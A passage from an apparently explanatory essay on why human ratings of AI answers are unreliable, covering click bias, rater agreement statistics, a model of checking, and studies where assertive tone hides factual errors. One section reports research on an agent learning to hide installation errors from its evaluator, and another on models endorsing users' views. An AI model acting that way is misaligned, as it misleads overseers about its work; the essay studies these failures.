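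The first factor depends heavily on position. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017, originally 2005) tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements. They found clicks "informative but biased". Clicks were hard to interpret as absolute measures of relevance, but preferences between results inferred from them were reasonably accurate on average. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes a search engine whose users clicked the fifth result for only about 5 per cent of queries. They clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when researchers moved it to first or second place. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025), a court exhibit describes an early Google click measure that was also biased by the position of the link, for which Google had to develop an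 adjustment.

The effect of position on clicks is fairly easy to correct for, because a search engine can swap neighbouring results at random and see whether the clicks follow the page or stay with the position. Swapping doesn't remove the effect of a title, since the title moves with the page.

Charles Clarke, who later helped organise the health track, studied captions in the logs of Microsoft's Windows Live search engine. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search* (Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues, 2007), he and his co-authors looked for inversions, their term for cases where a result got more clicks than the one directly above it. Searchers tend to favour the higher result, so an inversion suggests a real preference for the lower one. The team counted only the first click after each query.

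For 355 inversions, assessors had already graded both pages for relevance on a six-point scale, after viewing the pages themselves and not the captions. The more-clicked page had the higher grade in 33.5 per cent of cases, the same grade in 37.7 per cent and the lower grade in 28.7 per cent. Leaving out the ties, clicks agreed with the assessors 119 times and disagreed 102 times, which is not much better than chance. These figures don't measure how reliable clicks are in general, because inversions are by definition the cases where clicks contradict the search engine's order, and that order was often right.

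The team then compared nearly 5,000 inversions with a similar number of pairs of neighbouring results in which the higher one had got more clicks, matched as closely as possible for position and number of clicks. A caption feature that made no difference to clicks would favour the lower result about equally often in both sets, but several features favoured it more often in the inversions. Where only one of the two captions contained the word "official", it was the lower one in 60 per cent of the inversions and 38 per cent of the comparison pairs. Where one title matched more of the query words than the other, the figures were 59 and 49 per cent. Shorter, simpler web addresses also attracted clicks, as did summaries that read like sentences instead of lists of words.

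Some of these preferences are sensible. A person looking for a company's website is right to want the official one. The comparison of captions also did not control for how relevant the pages were. But good judgement less easily explains why the words "encyclopedia", "wikipedia" and "medlineplus" all went with fewer clicks, which surprised the researchers. MedlinePlus is the US National Library of Medicine's health site for the public, the kind of source that TREC told its assessors to trust. The searchers may have wanted something other than a reference article, but the study's data can't show whether they did.

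In *Beyond Position Bias* (2010), Yue, Roehrig and Patel tested whether attractive captions inflate a page's apparent relevance. They ran their experiments on a commercial search engine, which a blog post about the work, *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), identifies as Google's. According to the post, they used live tests to examine how click rates changed with the bolding of words in titles and summaries. Bolding a caption doesn't change the page itself, but they found substantial evidence of a bias towards results with more attractive titles. Sarvi, Vardasbi and colleagues found a similar effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks* (2023), where an item in a given position got more clicks when it stood out from its neighbours.

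The effect also appears when people are asked for an opinion, not just when they click quickly. *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality* compared versions of search summaries that differed in a single attribute, such as length. Different groups of people saw different versions and answered questions about the quality of the results. Some changes made no difference, but others produced a halo effect, in which people also gave higher ratings to qualities unrelated to the change.

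Searchers who open a disappointing page can usually tell within a minute that it isn't what they wanted, but by then the search engine has logged the click. After reading the page, they could judge its relevance as well as any assessor, but they still wouldn't know whether its advice about putting ice on a burn was correct. The important difference between labels is how much the person could check before the label was recorded, and this varies within both search and assistant rating. A rater of assistant answers, for example, can easily verify that an answer requested in French is in French. The two jobs have also begun to overlap. In September 2025, Google revised its rater manual to include examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results, as Search Engine Land noted in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.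 An assessor who grades one of these summaries on treating burns has the same difficulty checking the advice as someone comparing two chatbot answers on the subject.

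## What a rater can and cannot check in an assistant's answer

Suppose the person with arthritis had asked for an answer in under 50 words. A rater who has never heard of the WD-40 remedy could still check that both answers address the question and that only Answer A keeps to the limit, since Answer B is four times as long. The rater could also spot the contradiction if one step in B was to leave the oil on overnight and a later one was to wash it off within the hour. A refusal to discuss home remedies would be just as easy to recognize, although it would be harder to judge whether refusing was right.

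A rater can check all of these with only the request and the answer, but that doesn't make them easy to check. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, had people compare pairs of paragraph-long answers. Each pair took about two minutes and a lot of concentration. The task was hardest when part of an answer was correct and the rest contradicted or repeated it. One answer, on why most boats are white, mentions an "airbreathing function" that helps boats stay afloat and would suit a pirate. A rater can tell that this is wrong without looking anything up, but a tired rater might miss it.

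Rating forms often mix questions that raters can settle by reading the answer with questions that they can't. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists an overall quality score and eleven yes-or-no items that OpenAI's raters filled in for InstructGPT's answers. A rater can see whether an answer satisfies a stated constraint, contains violence or expresses an opinion, but can't always tell from reading it whether its advice is harmful. An earlier version of the form also asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the item because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer.

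### Requests with little hidden

For rewriting, changes of tone and brainstorming, a rater can check nearly everything by reading the answers. If a user wants a politer version of an email to their landlord about a leak, the rater can compare both rewrites with the original to see which is politer and whether either omits the leak's date. If a user wants five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career, the rater can count the ideas and notice whether two are the same. The ideas don't have to be true, and the user will choose among them. Summaries are similar if the rater has the source text, because the rater can find invented details by comparing the two.

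Raters will still disagree about these, as the annotators did about the journey to Paris, but the developer mostly wanted to learn what the raters prefer.

"Generation" was the largest category of requests used for InstructGPT's reward model, at 45.6 per cent. It could include a story about a bear at the beach, which has almost nothing to verify, or an article about bears, which has many facts to check. Open questions, which call for facts from outside the request, made up 12.4 per cent, brainstorming 11.2 per cent and rewriting 6.6 per cent. These requests came mostly from early customers, so they aren't evidence of what people ask assistants now.

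### What a check would take

Checking a factual claim usually requires looking it up. A rater who searches for WD-40 and arthritis can find Pharmacist's Letter, which describes the remedy as unproven. Answer B's explanation, that light oils reduce friction in a stiff joint, takes longer to check. It sounds right because oil does reduce friction in hinges, but the rater has to find out whether oil rubbed on the skin ever reaches the surfaces inside a finger joint.

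Omissions are harder to check because there is no sentence to look up. B seems cautious because it mentions a patch test, but it doesn't mention that some people reportedly developed pneumonia after inhaling the spray. To notice this, a rater would have to know about the risk already or read enough to work out what a good answer should contain.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an expert comparing two answers to the question of why people go bald on top and not at the sides. The expert preferred the answer that gave a hormonal and an environmental cause to the one that gave a single theory. Any careful reader could have seen that the first answer covered more. The expert also pointed out that both answers left out genetics, which nobody could have learned by comparing them.

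Reasoning falls in between, because all of it may be on the page but finding a mistake can take training. B's argument is roughly that oil loosens stiff things, arthritic joints are stiff, and so oil loosens arthritic joints. Many people will spot the gap, but far fewer would spot the wrong statistical test in an analysis of a drug trial, although that mistake is just as visible to someone with the training. Even an expert would normally run code to check it, and would then have to think of the right inputs. A function that averages a list of numbers can work on every list the rater tries and crash on an empty one.

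Someone has to follow advice and wait to find out whether it works, and even then they may not know. A user who rubs WD-40 on an arthritic hand for a week and feels better has little evidence that the oil helped, because arthritis pain comes and goes, and rubbing a sore hand can feel good whatever is on it. Isolating the oil's effect would take a trial with a comparison group.

### Search, experience and credence

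Economists developed terms for what shoppers can judge about a product, and these also describe what a rater can check in an assistant's answer. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, trace the terms to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated search goods, which a shopper can judge before buying, from experience goods, which a shopper has to use first ("search" here means shopping around). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

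One product can have all three kinds of quality, so Katyal and Kesari consider "attributes" a more precise term. They quote the legal scholar Ariel Katz on a can of tuna. Looking like a can of tuna is a search attribute, and tasting like tuna is an experience attribute. Actually being tuna and being safe to eat are credence attributes.

An assistant's answer has the same three kinds of attribute. Its length is a search attribute, how a recipe turns out is an experience attribute, and whether the recommended oil helped the joint is a credence attribute. Unlike a buyer looking at a sealed can, a rater can inspect the whole answer before choosing. This makes it easy to forget that the answer's correctness may remain unknown even after the user has acted on it.

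Darby and Karni's example was repairs, where the customer usually buys the diagnosis and the repair from the same person. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the idea to language models that act as experts. In the experiments, a customer has either a big problem or a small one, and only the expert knows which. An expensive treatment solves either problem, and a cheap one solves only the small problem. If a customer with a small problem receives the expensive treatment, the problem is solved, so the customer can't tell from the result that the cheap treatment would also have worked.

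Erlei's experts are only partly analogous to assistants, because they always receive the correct diagnosis but may use it to their own advantage. The market worked much better when customers could see what objective an AI expert was following. An assistant that recommends WD-40 may have nothing to gain and still be wrong, and disclosing its objectives would not reveal the mistake.

Labelling, another remedy from economics, applies better here. Katyal and Kesari explain that it can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, because the shopper can read the label. TREC did something similar when its organisers supplied the answer on burns and ice. *LFQA-E* (2024) does it for long answers by giving raters a reference text. The raters pick out the key information and check whether each answer contains similar statements. They can then check accuracy and completeness by reading, but only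 as far as the reference is accurate and complete.

### What experts notice

Most of Krishna and colleagues' raters were computer science graduate students, but the questions, taken from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, covered history, politics and biology. Although the raters could use Wikipedia, they found correctness hard to assess and said experts would judge it better.

Krishna and colleagues tested a system that was supposed to base its answers on relevant Wikipedia passages, and also ran it with random passages. In one configuration, raters preferred the answers produced with relevant passages by 40 to 33 per cent. In another, they preferred those produced with random passages by 37 to 31 per cent. The rest were ties. This doesn't necessarily mean that raters couldn't tell good answers from bad, because other tests suggested that the system ignored the passages either way,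 so the two sets of answers may have been equally good. When raters compared the same configurations with the longest answer written by a person, they preferred the person's answer by 68 to 14 per cent and 72 to 17 per cent. They explained that both answers were often fluent but one eventually went off topic, which they could establish by reading.

Xu and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and economics, who reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The team compared 50 of the experts' written explanations for their choices with 50 from the non-expert raters of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and non-experts 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and non-experts 6 times; non-experts more often decided on conciseness or specific detail. For both groups,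 the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

One expert, comparing two answers about blood clots, noticed that one wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. WebGPT's raters, by contrast, generally judged accuracy by looking for support in the documents they were given, which covered only part of an answer.

The counts probably exaggerate the difference. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts had to explain their judgments, while WebGPT's raters could choose not to. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. Experts also disagreed about which answer was better, with kappas from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts weighing qualities differently. Because an overall preference doesn't show where the errors are, *Localizing and Mitigating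 Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) had experts mark the faulty passages in answers to 698 questions and explain each fault, which also meant they didn't have to weigh one quality against another.

How closely an expert's field matches the question also seems to matter. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to evaluate long AI-written reports on computer science. In the near-expert setting, four experts judged reports on existing questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, all five wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately. The experts flagged passages irrelevant to the question, and a language model judge did the same.

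The researchers then went back to 20 reports with especially large disagreements between expert and judge, which contained 151 disputed passages. For each passage, the expert could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both settings, experts kept their own verdict only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often, while deep experts generally called the difference subjective. Deep experts' original relevance ratings had agreed with the judge more often than near-experts' had, in 54.7 per cent of comparisons against 43.3 per cent, so greater hostility to the judge doesn't explain the difference.

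The disputes were about relevance, which a search assessor can usually settle by reading. In a specialised report, though, it takes expertise to tell whether a passage on a neighbouring technique bears on the question. But the deep experts had also written the questions, as TREC's assessors usually do, so they may have been surer of what was relevant because they knew what they had meant. The significance test (p = 0.004) also appears to treat the 151 disputes as independent, although they came from a handful of people. Nobody established who was right, so some near-experts who gave way may have been correcting a mistake.

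### Agreement that sounds like support

Untrained raters miss some qualities even when they are visible in the text. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post as a friend, as a therapist and with no role. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the model more often endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame when it replied as a friend, and more often suggested another way of seeing things when it replied as a therapist.

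The team asked 94 American adults to look for these behaviours in a sample of the replies. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters found 18 of them (60 per cent). The lay raters scored the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness on average and the therapist's 2.78, which were equivalent by the researchers' test. A developer who looked only at these scores would have missed the difference between the two sets of replies.

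The trained annotators also had trouble identifying endorsement. Their kappa for agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, so the 30 instances are probably the clearer ones. Endorsement can also be the right response, for example when a landlord has behaved badly, but no rater can establish that from the tenant's post alone. Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected readers, which would have required a study over time.

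### How often raters agree

Developers often report agreement between raters as a sign of good data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also used a second group of raters who produced no training data and had not taken its screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the training raters, who agreed 72.6 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's helpfulness data came from crowdworkers, selected mainly for how well they wrote, who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 per cent of the time on average, and calls this poor. The figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because it doesn't measure agreement among the crowdworkers themselves.

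The table also includes figures from two earlier OpenAI projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and from two later studies, *RMB* (2024) and Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025).

| Source | Date | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | September 2019 | Researchers with hired raters, choosing among four texts | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
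| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | September 2020 | Raters with one another | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | March 2022 | Raters with one another | 72.6% (training group), 77.3% (second group) |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | April 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
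| *RMB* | October 2024 | Students with one another | 70% (helpfulness), 86% (harmlessness) |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | January 2025 | Students with one another, "no preference" allowed | 59% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 2026 | Experts with one another, ties allowed | 55.0% |

Random guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement with four options and 50 per cent with two. Allowing ties lowers measured agreement, because it counts as a disagreement when one rater chooses a tie and another states a preference. When Hwang and colleagues gave half credit for those cases, agreement rose from 55.0 to 82.9 per cent.

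None of these figures measures accuracy. Suppose 84 out of 100 raters choose Answer A, which is right about WD-40, and 16 choose Answer B. Two raters picked at random will agree about 73 per cent of the time, close to the figure for InstructGPT's training raters. They would agree just as often if 84 chose B and 16 chose A, because the agreement rate depends only on the sizes of the two groups.

A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Voting helped there because anyone can compare a summary with the original post. But if 84 in 100 raters choose the wrong label, a majority of three would choose it about 93 per cent of the time.

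Low agreement between raters doesn't show that they are wrong. *Diverging Preferences* traces disagreements to vague requests, tastes in style and attitudes to refusals, as well as to errors. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, both by choosing between the two answers and by scoring each one separately. A student's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60 per cent of the time, about as often as two students' choices matched. Few of the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did so in the other. Language models' labels for the same data tended to agree more than the students' did, which the researchers suggest may reflect a shared bias.

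Measuring the accuracy of labels requires comparing them with something other than more labels of the same kind. In Anthropic's data, for example, workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The company had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Every worker might have agreed that an answer with such links was better, but one click would have shown that the page didn't exist.

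## How raters judge what they cannot check

A worker who didn't click on those links still had to choose an answer. Raters in this position judge by what they can see. We can use a simple model to calculate how many of them would have to check for most of the labels to be correct.

### When one rater in five checks

Suppose that one of two answers is correct and the other is wrong. A rater checks them with probability v, and everyone who checks picks the correct one. A rater who doesn't check follows a surface feature, such as length, and so picks the wrong answer with probability q. The chance that a rater prefers the correct answer is then

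P(correct preferred) = v + (1 − v)(1 − q)

Suppose raters compare two answers about whether WD-40 helps arthritis, and Answer A is correct but Answer B is longer. If a fraction v = 0.2 of raters look it up and choose A, and a fraction q = 0.7 of the others choose B, then A gets v + (1 − v)(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 of the votes. The first term covers raters who checked, and the second covers raters who didn't check but chose correctly anyway. B gets the remaining 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

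More raters of this kind would not help, as the earlier vote on WD-40 showed. For comparison, the table gives the chance that a majority vote picks the correct answer when each reader is right 60 per cent of the time and the readers go wrong for unrelated reasons. One might misread a sentence, for example, while another misremembers a fact.

| People voting | Each right 44% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
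|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 60% |
| 3 | 41% | 65% |
| 11 | 34% | 75% |
| 101 | 11% | 98% |

Nobody confers in either group, but the raters who don't check all respond to the same feature, so their errors are in the same direction. The readers' errors are independent and mostly cancel out, much as disagreements between search assessors left the system rankings largely stable.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman note that evidence from independent sources supports better predictions than overlapping evidence, yet people feel more confident when the evidence overlaps because it looks consistent. A developer makes the same mistake by treating a hundred raters who are all swayed by an answer's length as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

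How much checking would be enough? The vote is tied when B's share, (1 − v)q, equals one half. Solving for v gives

v = (2q − 1) / (2q)

which is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, when q is 0.7. Near this point a little more checking makes a large difference. If 35 per cent of raters checked instead of 20, a majority of 101 would be right about 82 per cent of the time. The stronger the pull of the feature, the more checking it takes, up to half of all raters when everyone else follows the feature. If q is one half or less, the correct answer doesn't need any checkers to avoid losing.

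The Bradley–Terry formula turns the same vote into a difference in reward. A model that fits it exactly has

s_correct − s_wrong = ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24

so it scores the wrong answer 0.24 higher. With one label per pair, the reward model picks this up from thousands of pairs in which the longer answer tended to win.

These values of v and q are illustrative. Real raters check some claims and not others, get some checks wrong, and probably check more when an answer looks suspicious. The feature can also favour the correct answer. If A were the longer one, the same raters would choose it 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 per cent of the time, and the model would score it 1.15 higher.

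This makes the problem hard to notice in an audit. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 80 per cent of pairs. Labels are then right about 70 per cent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.44), which looks acceptable. But in the fifth of pairs where the shorter answer is correct, most raters choose the wrong one.

### A shortcut or a reasonable guess

There are two ways to understand a rater who goes by length. One is that the rater takes a mental shortcut without noticing. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018, originally 2002) calls this attribute substitution. A person asked to judge one attribute judges a related one instead, because it comes to mind more easily, and so offers "a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked". A rater asked which answer is more accurate might instead decide which one looks more thorough.

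The lecture describes a strict test of the idea. Graduate students in psychology read a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious student with a need for order and a dull, mechanical writing style, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. A second group ranked the fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each, and a third estimated how common the fields were. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, and they told the first group that it came from personality tests of doubtful value, taken when Tom was at school. The average likelihood rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, even though such weak evidence should have led the first group to favour the larger fields.

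Research on persuasion describes something similar. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) distinguishes persuasion through thinking about the arguments from persuasion through peripheral cues, such as who is speaking. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates magazine advertisements with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or by ordinary people. Argument quality had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, while the endorser had more effect on those who were less involved.

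Length can be a peripheral cue too. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) cite an experiment in which people who seemed to rely on simple rules agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. They add that people often notice differences in argument quality only when they assess the content carefully.

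The advertising experiment varied how much people cared, but a rater may care and still not know enough. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong' And ‘Weak' Arguments* (2002) explains that people need both motivation and ability to follow the arguments, and fall back on cues if they lack either. Better pay or stricter attention checks can motivate raters, but they don't give them the knowledge to judge whether oil reaches the inside of a finger joint.

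The rater can also be seen as making a sensible guess. *Judgment under Uncertainty* compares rules of thumb to the way people judge distance. A mountain with a blurred outline looks further away than one with a sharp outline. This rule is partly valid because distant things do look less sharp, but it misleads people when the air is unusually hazy or clear. Length and references may work in the same way. A person who writes a long answer with references has usually put some effort into it, so a reader who can't check the content has a reason to prefer it.

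A rater like that does best by following the feature every time. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 70 per cent of pairs and the rater can check one pair in five. Always choosing the longer answer in the other pairs gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 per cent correct labels. A rater who follows length only seven times in ten gets 66 per cent. But when the longer answer is wrong, the first rater picks the correct one only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the second. Always following length therefore produces more accurate labels on average, but all its errors favour the longer answer.

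Some findings fit the shortcut better. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, who printed true and false statements in black or yellow ink on white paper. After one reading, people judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at about the chance rate. Ink colour is no evidence of whether a statement is true. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to value dense text and many references, regardless of whether the references were credible or relevant. A person making a careful inference would presumably give less credit for a reference that looked dubious. The evaluators also merged many separate criteria into a few general impressions and gave different reasons for identical scores.

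The two accounts suggest different remedies. Raters who are taking a shortcut might do better after a warning, while raters who are already making the best possible guess need more evidence. Kahneman's lecture gives a reason not to expect too much from warnings: people looking at a mountain know whether the day is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly don't. Raters probably also know that a language model can produce a long answer with a list of references with almost no effort. Even when the guess is reasonable, it depends on longer answers usually being better, which may stop being true once developers train an assistant on the guesses.

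### Evaluators who see part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a mathematical study of what an assistant learns when the person evaluating it sees only part of what it did.

In one example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log of the results. The second installation may fail, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, that log looks better than one with an error message, and the agent learns from training to hide errors.

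To generalise this, let G be the true value of what an agent did, and G_obs the value it appears to have. The evaluator arrives at G_obs by considering everything that could have produced the log and averaging the values, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. They then choose between two logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to apparent values. A training method that assumes the evaluator saw everything will recover G_obs from those choices, when the developer wanted G. The difference between the two consists of overestimation and underestimation:

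E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)
G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻

If the agent that looks best is not the one that is truly best, it has a higher average apparent value and a lower average true value than the truly best agent. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation when it comes with a higher apparent value, whether or not the agent intends it. They call it overjustification when an agent gives up true value to reduce underestimation. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan what to do next. An assistant would be doing much the same if it padded a correct answer with evidence of effort because raters might otherwise underrate the answer.

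The person judging the WD-40 answers has a different difficulty, since both texts are fully visible. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), extends the model to evaluators who see everything but can't assess it, such as someone who has a complete mathematical proof but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré represent an evaluator's belief as a list of features, such as correctness, with the strength the evaluator thinks each one has. The evaluator can be wrong about these strengths even when nothing is hidden.

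This also suggests that mistaken labels can still be useful. Lang and Forré use the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but evaluators watching on video approved because they thought it had grasped it. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the approval as a vote for grasping. Likewise, if someone voted for Answer B because they thought it was accurate, their vote is evidence that they want accurate, detailed advice, not that they want to be told to use hinge oil.

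Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the training method knew exactly. In four test settings, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback on logs can show how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. To use this method with real raters, a developer would first have to find out what they believed about each answer.

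### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well raters notice different kinds of error. They used four language models (two versions of Cohere's Command, Falcon 40B and MPT 30B) to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added texts written by people. One group of raters gave each of 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked each text for ten types of error.

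A rater can recognise many of these problems from the request and the answer: faulty grammar, repetition, a refusal of a reasonable request, the wrong format, irrelevant material, a contradiction within the answer, and an offer to do something a chatbot can't do, such as make a phone call. Inconsistency means the answer misrepresents something in the request, such as a figure in a news article. The remaining types are harmful content and factual errors. Raters were asked to consult Wikipedia or Google to check facts.

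The raters probably didn't check thoroughly. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 for each pair of texts marked for errors, a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every type of error on the list.

To measure agreement, the team had five people mark the same texts in a sample of 200 pairs. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which are much easier to spot.

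In some pairs, one text was deliberately replaced with the same model's response to a different request, so a rater might find a product description where a summary of a news article should be. Raters gave the mismatched text the lower score more than 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They also correctly marked it as irrelevant more often, and didn't mark it down for repetition or format. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched texts, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a text false or inconsistent, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters quickly formed a bad impression of the response and then expected to find errors in it.

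The team then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, explains that the weights should show how much each type of error matters to the people giving the scores. Six of the ten types had an effect, and the other four were too rare to tell. Refusal lowered the score the most, much more than factual errors or inconsistency did.

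One explanation is that people care less about accuracy than about getting an answer. Another is that the people giving overall scores didn't notice the factual errors. The regression can't separate these explanations, and the marks it relied on were incomplete, as the next experiment showed. Not noticing does seem to be part of the explanation, because looking for an error evidently made people give it more weight. The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error their scores followed the marks more closely than the other group's scores did.

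### The same models in a more assertive tone

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, with no such instruction in a fifth condition. They replaced the human-written texts with output from Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

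An instruction to sound authoritative might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers estimated the true error rates by carefully checking a subset of 300 texts themselves. They called their own marks "expert" annotations. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the raters and the researchers found each error. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent under the cautious instruction.

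| Error | Marked by | Cautious | No instruction | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Raters | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| | Researchers | 12.5 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| Inconsistency with the request | Raters | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| | Researchers | 14.6 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Repetition | Raters | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| | Researchers | 4.2 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Irrelevance | Raters | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| | Researchers | 14.6 | 10.2 | 5.3 |

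As the tone became more assertive, raters reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more, and the gap between them grew from about 5 percentage points to 22. Both groups found less irrelevance in the more assertive texts, and the gap stayed below 4 points in every column. Tone therefore distorted the raters' judgement of facts but not of relevance, which is what search assessors are asked to judge.

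The other two rows don't fit a simple division between what a rater can check by reading and what requires outside facts. Raters can find inconsistency and repetition on the page, but they still missed more of both in assertive texts. To catch a changed figure in a summary, a rater has to compare the summary with the article, which takes effort but no expertise. Tone seems to matter wherever checking is enough work that people are tempted to skip it.

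If every factual error the raters marked was real, they found about a fifth of the errors in texts written with no tone instruction and about a tenth in assertive texts. In the model at the start of this section, a surface feature influences only the people who don't check. Here an assertive tone may also have reduced how many people checked, or how well they did it, which would make the problem worse than in the model. The raters' figures are also lower because of how the team combined their marks. In the first experiment the team took the most common answer from four raters, and in the second they used a similar procedure, so an error that only one rater in four noticed would not count.

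The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each of the five kinds of instruction, 300 in total, so their 20.3 and 24.6 per cent amount to roughly 12 and 14 texts. That is very weak evidence that assertive texts actually contained more errors. There is better evidence that raters reported fewer errors in assertive texts, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers ignored the instructions and grouped all the texts by how assertive they seemed to raters. Cautious texts may have contained fewer errors simply because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

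The experts were the researchers themselves, who were not specialists in the subjects of the texts and were testing their own idea. An assertive text is easy to recognise, so they could have searched it harder for errors without meaning to. They acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased, but Hosking says their interest in the study made them take the time to check carefully. Independent checkers would have made the result more convincing. Other studies have since tested tone in other ways.

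Complex language had no comparable effect on how well raters spotted factual errors, although the team had expected one. Raters found errors in 5.1 per cent of the simple texts and 4.4 per cent of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0 and 18.6 per cent. So not every style that sounds learned makes raters more lenient. Complexity did seem to hide repetition, which raters found in 3.2 per cent of the complex texts and the researchers in 15.2 per cent.

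Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). This doesn't establish that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also seem more assertive to people. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than it increases quality. However, the two models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, though by a different method.

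## Length and formatting in human votes

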